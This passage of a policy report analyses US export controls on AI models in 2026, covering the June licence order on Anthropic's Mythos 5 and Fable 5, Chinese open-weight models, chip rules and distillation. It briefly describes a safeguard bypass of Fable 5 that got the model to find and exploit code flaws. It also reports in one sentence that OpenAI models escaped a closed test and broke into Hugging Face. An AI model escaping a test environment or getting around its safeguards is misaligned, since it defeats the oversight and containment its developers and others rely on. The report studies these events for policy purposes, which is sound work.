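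Ergo would have counted under the 2025 exemption, but it would not count under Part 768 because it is American. Mistral's Large 4 is foreign, but K3.1 Pro remained the top open-weight model overall after Large 4's release, so a foreign-availability claim based on Large 4 would cover fewer American models than one based on K3.1 Pro.

### Findings

On the evidence available in early December 2026, the published models pass three of the four tests. They pass the fourth, comparable quality, only against some closed models and for some uses.

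| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | Met. Anyone with an internet connection can download the weights. |
| Non-US source | Met by the Chinese models and by Mistral's Large 4, but not by Amazon's Ergo. |
| Sufficient quantity | Met for the files. Chips limit large-scale use, as they would for an American model of similar size. |
| Comparable quality: general use | Met for closed models on public sale before September 2026, including Claude Fable 5. On one index, also met for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Not met for Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. |
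| Comparable quality: offensive cyber use | Met for Claude Opus 4.5, and for Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Not met for Mythos Preview in the July tests, and not shown since. |

The finding for general use depends on K3.1 Pro, so it dates only from 4 November. Fable 5 had been on sale since about 9 June, so its lead over published models on Raschka's index lasted roughly five months. Mythos Preview is harder to rank against published models because CAISI compared it only with weaker open ones. It scored 80 per cent on PortBench, against 42 per cent for GLM-5.2, so in July no published model matched it in software engineering either.

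On cyber, K3 comes closer to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 than to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 41 and 38 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, compared with 57 for Mythos Preview and 32 for K3 in the joint test. GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two sets of results, so small differences between them mean little. GLM-5.3, K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash may since have caught up with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but officials would need to run the same tests on all of these models before making a finding.

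A foreign availability claim that succeeds on performance could still fail on training compute, because ECCN 4E091 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 each used at most a twentieth of that, and K3 probably used a quarter or a fifth. The 2025 exemption would probably not have covered closed models above the threshold, so they would still have needed a licence, even where K3.1 Pro outperformed them.

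## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Anthropic argued that other models, including a Chinese one, could do what had alarmed the government. Commerce did not mention the availability of comparable models among its reasons for lifting the order.

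### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to ask for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

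Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on this. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next few hours differ. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to a source familiar with Anthropic, the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if officials made the request that same day.

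At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that a stated export needs a licence. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered some of Anthropic's own staff, but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents, who don't count as foreign persons. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

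Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users that night. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, though only for users the government had approved. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

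### The legal basis

The government had not published the letter, so early accounts of the order's legal basis were partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed to the government's power to send is-informed letters about exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

The letter itself cites two other provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

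- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

An export control expert said that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reuters also reported that Lutnick warned in the letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But he gave no evidence for this and, as Bloomberg noted, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

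The military-intelligence provision is an odd basis for such a broad order, because it concerns specific countries, while the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A worldwide rule makes some sense for an online service, because users can hide their location. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that the order did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding the answers abroad.

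It is also unclear whether Commerce followed the procedure in section 4817. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which other departments review, but that does not settle whether section 4817 requires a process of its own.

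The answer matters for foreign availability because, under section 4817, officials who identify a technology must consider its development abroad. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether officials compared Anthropic's models with foreign ones.

Commerce might instead have relied on ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's entry for model weights, but that entry would have been of little use here because it did not cover access through an API. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dismissed this option on the ground that BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025, but the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026.

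The June order also had no equivalent to that entry's exemption for closed models below the best published one. It named two models instead of setting a threshold, so even a much stronger published model would not have automatically ended the licence requirement for them.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the order could cover them only if Commerce treated something else as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered three things that might count as the export: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

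The model weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected foreign employees who work with them and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could even have kept out researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The argument for treating a model's answers as exports relies on the EAR's definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use certain other items. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be controlled technology. Sending it to someone abroad would then be an export, even if that person never received the model. But this theory would cover only some answers, and not, for example, a recipe or a translated email. Harvard Law Review also noted that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, without saying which answers were dangerous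 or which controlled items they would help someone develop.

To restrict all access, Commerce had to argue that using a model amounts to a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review suggested the government might rely on the risk of distillation, since Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way.

The regulations give this argument little support. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argued that distillation is similar, because it is also a laborious way to extract something the user never received. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can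 transfer a capability without revealing how the original model works. That difference may be a good reason to change the rule, but it doesn't make access a release under the current one.

BIS had also told industry for years that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown cited advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

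In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) set out the case for the government. The argument is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This explains why the government would want to control access, but it does not show that sending an answer from a server releases the model.

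Harvard Law Review also raised a possible defence for Anthropic under section 734.7, the publication exclusion. This defence looks weak because Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, but nobody outside the company could copy or redistribute the weights.

No court ruled on the order's legality. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. The critics had the better reading of the regulations, but Legion could still have lost under the strict standard from the Changji Esquel case.

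### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic first made its argument about availability on the day of the order, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic wrote that other public models could also find them without a bypass, but named only OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

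On 30 June Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight other models that Anthropic listed could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that the problem existed in other leading models and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). R Street asked why the government had not restricted GPT-5.5 as well. That is a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but GPT-5.5 is not evidence of foreign availability, because it is American and Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter too. The government did ask OpenAI to limit its next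 model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Kimi K2.7 is better evidence, since Commerce cannot withdraw a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

The administration's public defence focused on the danger of the bypass. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable, a much more serious description than Anthropic's. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model* reports that he also said Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as something close to a cyberweapon. Neither point addresses the claim that other models could produce the same results. The House members asked Lutnick whether publicly available models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him, and requested the results of any tests the department had run.

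### A shared flaw is not an equivalent model

Anthropic's tests are too narrow to establish foreign availability. They compared models on the tasks in one report, whereas Part 768 compares whole items. Models with very different capabilities can complete the same easy task, and reproducing the exploit was probably easy, since even Haiku 4.5 could do it.

Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so by its own account the model's full capability had no equivalent. Government tests in July also found published models well behind the earlier Mythos Preview.

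The argument works better as one about marginal risk, the standard NTIA recommended in 2024. If anyone can get the same results from Kimi K2.7, the bypass adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has proposed a formal test of this in its draft system for scoring jailbreaks, which gives a technique a low "capability gain" score if weaker, widely available models can reach the same capability.

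Even so, the government could reasonably worry about a bypass that had so far revealed nothing important, because someone who gets past the safeguards on an easy task might later do so on a dangerous one. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour), but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. How much that matters depends on how well the safeguards hold and how quickly Anthropic can repair them, and Kimi K2.7's abilities affect neither.

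The proper comparison also depends on whether the export is model weights or access to a hosted service. For a control on weights, officials would need to compare the models' full abilities, without safeguards. A customer of the hosted service gets only what the safeguards let through. Under the system Anthropic described on 30 June, Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Commerce had never restricted. If the safeguards work, the order denied foreign users little help with hacking beyond what another Anthropic model already offered.

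A formal claim of foreign availability would not have helped Anthropic in June. It is doubtful that Part 768 covers an order of this kind, and a decision could have taken months. If the order had lasted until November, Anthropic would have had a stronger case for releasing Fable 5 to ordinary foreign users, because by then Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it on a general index. But no published model was yet known to match Mythos 5 at hacking.

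### Chinese alternatives

Some critics thought that the order would send customers to Chinese models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser described both releases as responses to American policy and wrote that "none of this" was a coincidence. Z.ai could have changed its marketing within a day, but it must have trained the model well before the order.

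They argue more convincingly that foreign customers had now seen an American model disappear without warning. A company that used Fable 5 for office work or programming could use GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese model, for much of that work. Losing such customers is a drawback of the control, but it doesn't show that the control failed to keep Mythos-level hacking capabilities from a hostile government, because GLM-5.2 did not have them.

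### Why Commerce lifted the order

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the approved users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Commerce had evaluated the risk that the models might be diverted to people who should not have them.

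Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that his letter also listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity.

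These reasons did not include the availability of comparable models elsewhere. BIS had recognised when it wrote the 2025 exemption that such availability could affect diversion risk, but Lutnick connected the lower risk with Anthropic's cooperation.

Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 also suggest that its comparison with other models did not settle the matter. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic would have had little reason to block the results if officials had accepted that they didn't matter because other models could produce them. The comparison may still have helped Anthropic in private by persuading officials that the bypass was minor.

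Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter sets no criteria for that decision and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies did not cooperate with the government before release.

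## The 2026 dispute over what controls can still achieve

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials in Washington discussed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and American companies campaigned against restrictions on open models. By mid-October the government had not banned the Chinese models, and in November it tightened controls on chips instead. People disagreed about whether controls on American models still denied anyone anything, how much a lead of a few months was worth, and whether the government should instead control chips or publication.

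### The reaction to Kimi K3

Much of the argument took place in the eleven days between Moonshot's announcement of K3 and its release of the weights on 27 July. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, cites an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had already tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open-source models, and that K3 had revived the effort. There was also commercial pressure, as many companies preferred Chinese models to the more powerful but more expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI (CNA, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, 2026).

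Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that some officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for such distillation.

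One measure under discussion, adding Moonshot to the Entity List, would cut the company off from most American exports, including chips, but Americans could still download K3. Another, a ban on using K3 in the United States, would affect only Americans. Neither would make a control on American weights more effective, because foreign buyers would still have K3.

On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter does not mention China. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't recall them or easily trace modified versions, but opposed "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a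 few closed models creates single points of failure.

An incident in July supported the point about defenders. Closed-weight models from the American company OpenAI escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face responded partly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). This is only one case, and Hugging Face might have managed as well with another model.

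OpenAI was among the companies that signed, but about a week earlier its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had criticized open weights. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recounts that he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Developers have a harder time recovering the cost of training a model that anyone can download for free.

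### The August review framework

In June President Trump signed an executive order requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials described the framework to AI companies. It asked only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them, and submission was voluntary, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The administration did not publish the framework. Officials told the companies that they were considering whether to add open-weight models later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

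The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. The first is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so reviewing them would achieve little. The second is that the administration wanted more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open models.

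The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a review can also measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. That result matters more for an open model because its developer can't withdraw it after release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, which shows that a developer can still act on such a concern before release, even if the effect in that case was modest.

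MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but argues that the framework should cover them. He calls the framework voluntary in name only, because the government could use export controls against a company that refuses to cooperate. After the June order on Anthropic, that is a credible threat to a company with a closed model, but little threat to one that has already published its weights.

### What the government has done since

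| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese model developers to the Entity List | Would cut them off from most American exports | The government had not done this over distillation by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would stop federal agencies using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Would stop the Defense Department using models from Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, or models derived from them | Not law by mid-October |
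| BIS rule on remote access to chips | Requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

The first three rows come from Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The two bills concern what American agencies and their suppliers use. They could shrink the US market for Chinese models, since a software company might avoid those models to keep its government customers, but foreign buyers would have the same choice of models as before.

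### The case that controls mainly push users to Chinese models

Critics of the controls argue that a foreign company that loses access to an American model will use a Chinese one. The control then denies the company very little, and the American developer loses a customer. Once the company has built its software around the Chinese model, it may not come back. In Sharma's version of the argument, Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products around them, as Sharma says Huawei did in telecoms.

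The International Center for Law & Economics wants the government to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal of the June order on Anthropic showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

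This argument is strong for ordinary uses such as programming and office work. By November a foreign company could download a model that matched most of the closed models on sale in the summer. Foreign customers may also stay wary of American models long after a control ends.

The lifting of the June order is weak evidence for Cody's view, because Commerce did not mention foreign models when it lifted the order. Lifting controls also would not remove the price advantage that led companies to choose Chinese models in late July, when the June order had ended and BIS was not enforcing its control on weights.

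Much of the harm these critics describe also comes from controlling access rather than weights. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their leading models and keep the weights, so a licence requirement limited to weights would cost them few sales. The June order was so disruptive because it covered any foreign national's use of the models, inside or outside the United States, which led Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone.

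The claim that export controls deny nothing was wrong about hacking in July, when no open-weight model in the government tests came close to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models have improved since then, but nobody has shown that any of them matches Mythos Preview.

### The case for protecting a lead of months

Supporters of the controls can accept that open models will catch up and still think the delay is worthwhile. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He writes that defenders need a better model than attackers, and need it first, because if both sides get the same model at the same time, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

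The value of a lead depends on how fast defenders can use it. Let L be the number of months before an open-weight model matches a new closed one, and D the number of months defenders need to fix most of the flaws that the closed model can find.

#### Illustration: 1,000 flaws and a six-month lead

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 unknown flaws that defenders can fix. Its developer gives defenders access immediately, and they fix the flaws at a steady rate over D months. Attackers have nothing as good until an open-weight model catches up after L months. The danger can be measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for a month while attackers have a model that can find it.

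If L is greater than D, defenders finish before attackers get the capability, and the exposure is zero. If L is less than D, a share of 1 − L/D of the flaws is still open when the open model arrives. That number falls steadily to zero over the remaining D − L months, so the total exposure is:

1,000 × (1 − L/D) × (D − L) / 2

The table uses L = 6 and compares fast patching with slow patching. For theft, the month of the theft replaces L.

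| When attackers get the capability | Exposure if D = 4 | Exposure if D = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2,000 flaw-months | 6,000 flaw-months |
| After 1 month, by stealing the weights | 1,125 | 5,042 |
| After 6 months, from an open-weight model | 0 | 1,500 |

A lead (L) is still valuable when it is shorter than the patching period (D). If patching takes 12 months, a six-month lead prevents three-quarters of the exposure, because more flaws are unpatched in the early months than later.

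Theft removes much of this benefit. If a hostile state steals the weights after one month, its exposure figure rises from zero to 1,125 flaw-months when patching is fast, and from 1,500 to 5,042 when patching is slow. Other attackers still have to wait six months, unless the thief posts the weights online. The main protection against theft is the developer's own security, although a licence requirement can help indirectly by reducing the number of places where a company stores the weights.

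#### How realistic the illustration is

The latest estimate of the cyber lag, six to seven months, is close to the L in the table. D varies much more, because a browser that updates itself may be fixed in a few weeks while a factory may run old software for years. A flaw stays open until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. An attacker could therefore exploit some flaws with a weaker model that is already public, so the illustration overstates the benefit of the lead.

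Defenders also need access to the better model, and the June order cut all of them off for two weeks. Many maintainers of widely used software live outside the United States. A control that keeps them from using the model makes D longer, which could offset some of the benefit of keeping the model from attackers.

Supporters of this view also tend to overstate how much the control contributes to the lead. Most of the lead exists because companies keep their weights private for commercial reasons, and they would probably do so even without a licence requirement. A control on weights adds protection mainly when a company wants to send its weights somewhere the government considers unsafe.

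### Controls on chips

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between these two. He argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only if the government acts before publication or controls something that developers and users still need, such as advanced chips.

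In November, BIS chose to tighten controls on chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere.

Early signs suggest that this could slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the chip rule could push the launch into the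 first quarter of 2027 or later. These are anonymous forecasts made a week after the rule took effect, so they are not evidence that it has worked.

If the forecasts are right, chip controls would increase L. Suppose each major Moonshot release matches the closed models of three months earlier, which was about K3's lag when Moonshot published it. A capability that a closed model reaches just in time for the next release becomes public after three months, and one reached slightly too late takes a full release cycle longer. The average wait is then 3 + 6/2 = 6 months if releases come every six months, and 3 + 12/2 = 9 months if they come once a year. The real increase would be smaller because other companies publish models in between.

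Developers can also respond by using computing power more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.ai made up for part of its shortage of computing power without building a larger model.

Chip controls cannot remove model weights that people have already downloaded. They would mainly affect later models, where a control on American weights could also still protect a lead.

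### Distillation and the idea of an independent foreign source

If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Fable, a practice known as distillation, then the American model that a control is meant to protect helped to produce its foreign substitute. Distillation therefore complicates the usual assumption behind a finding of foreign availability, which is that the foreign product would exist whatever the exporting country did.

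#### The allegations and the evidence

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models and had changed how it accessed them to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he considered fair. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

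The two claims about chips differ in law. BIS has long required a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even at an address in another country, and it confirmed this in guidance on 31 May (BIS 2026). It is less clear that renting them in Thailand in July broke a rule, because BIS did not adopt its broad licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies until November.

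If Kratsios meant Fable 5, Moonshot had little time to distill it. The model was publicly available for three days in June and then from 1 July, about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected many useful answers in that time and used them late in training. Fable 5 is much less likely to account for most of K3's ability, although Moonshot may also have distilled older American models.

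Other evidence suggests that distillation matters to Chinese developers in general. In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract its models' abilities, including their reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem. One of the Business Times sources said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue, and the Business Times source is anonymous. Neither account establishes what Moonshot did with K3.

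#### Does a distilled model count?

Under Part 768, a foreign model that draws on American ideas would probably still count as coming from a non-US source, because the test concerns the supplier's location and whether it falls under American jurisdiction. Commerce decontrolled AT-class computers in 1989 because the Soviet bloc could buy comparable foreign machines, many of them copies of an American design by IBM.

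One argument for stricter controls draws on section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which would extend restrictions on Chinese models to models derived from them, including through distillation. By the same reasoning, a Chinese model distilled from Claude would be partly American, and the government could argue that it should not count as independent foreign supply.

That argument makes sense only for models that developers have not yet published. Once K3 is online, its origin makes no difference to what a buyer can do with it. Continuing to control Fable's weights because Moonshot copied Fable would not take K3 away from anyone. If later Chinese models depend on continued access to American ones, however, Americans can partly cut off the foreign supply. Doing so would fit the 1979 Act, which treated ending the foreign supply as an alternative to decontrol.

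#### Why a control on weights would not stop it

A company can distil a model from its answers without obtaining the weights, so a licence requirement limited to weights does not restrict distillation. The June order did cover access, but even a permanent version would have stopped honest foreign customers more reliably than a company that hides its identity.

Developers can do more themselves to limit extraction. Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning, keeps older models from accessing the reasoning of newer ones, and uses a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction. According to Zhou, Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning others can extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also acknowledges lost revenue and possible disruption to legitimate users.

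Distillers could move to a less protected American service, so Anthropic has asked other companies to adopt similar defences. David Sacks has suggested that such defences reduce the need for immediate government action. The signatories of the July letter also preferred narrow remedies, because developers use distillation legitimately to improve and test models. Defences against distillation may well do more to preserve an American lead than controls on weights, at least while distillation remains an important way for others to catch up.

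### Could the United States license publication?

The government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. BIS could do this by adding certain weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, which would also close the 2025 rule's gap for openly released weights.

The requirement would mainly affect American developers. The best published models are Chinese, and an American licensing rule would not stop Moonshot from publishing the next one. Michael Schiffer, writing in Just Security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Another Just Security article points out that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open release.

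These objections would be weaker if an American company were about to publish a model far better than any foreign open one. Stopping that release would deny attackers a capability they could not download elsewhere. In December 2026, the leading American open model was well behind K3.1 Pro, so the government had little reason to use such a power.

#### The free speech objection

The First Amendment normally protects publishing, and a licence requirement could be a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Whether that suspicion applies here depends partly on whether weights are speech.

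Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still describe a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A release often includes code and documentation, which have a stronger claim to protection than weights.

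An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be pure speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that weights may have some First Amendment protection but that this does not rule out safety laws.

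Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for the weights themselves, since nobody can read a trillion parameters and learn what the developer thinks. It is less decisive when a researcher publishes weights so that others can check a result. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

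In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the First Amendment did not protect it. In export licensing, by contrast, ECRA excludes the usual form of judicial review, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's models by letter without first giving the company a hearing. If courts treated weights as speech, BIS would probably need a new procedure, and perhaps a new statute, before it could license their publication.

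Foreign availability could regain some legal force in a First Amendment challenge. Congress no longer requires Commerce to lift a control because an item is available abroad, but under strict scrutiny the government would have to show that its restriction served its purpose. A developer could answer that anyone can already download an equivalent Chinese model, so stopping the American release protects nobody. A court might give that argument considerable weight.

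#### Restricting distribution after publication

MacCarthy proposes another way to deal with dangerous open models, in which the government would test models and ban the ones that fail. It would enforce the ban against the services that distribute or run them, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Critics reply that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so only law-abiding Americans would lose access. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only people who obey them, and argues that a ban can still make something harder to get.

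His argument is stronger for a model as large as K3 than for one that runs on a laptop. Most people who want to use K3 need a cloud company, and American law can reach many of those companies, but it can't easily reach a foreign host or a government with its own data centres. MacCarthy's answer is to cooperate with China on narrow, shared risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. China has not settled its own policy either. Webster notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

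## China's draft controls on its own frontier weights

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the country's largest and strongest AI models. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so their government could slow the supply in a way that the US government can't. The draft probably wouldn't slow it, because although a company would need a licence to publish a new model above the thresholds, the ministry says it would generally grant one automatically.

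### A duty in force and a draft list

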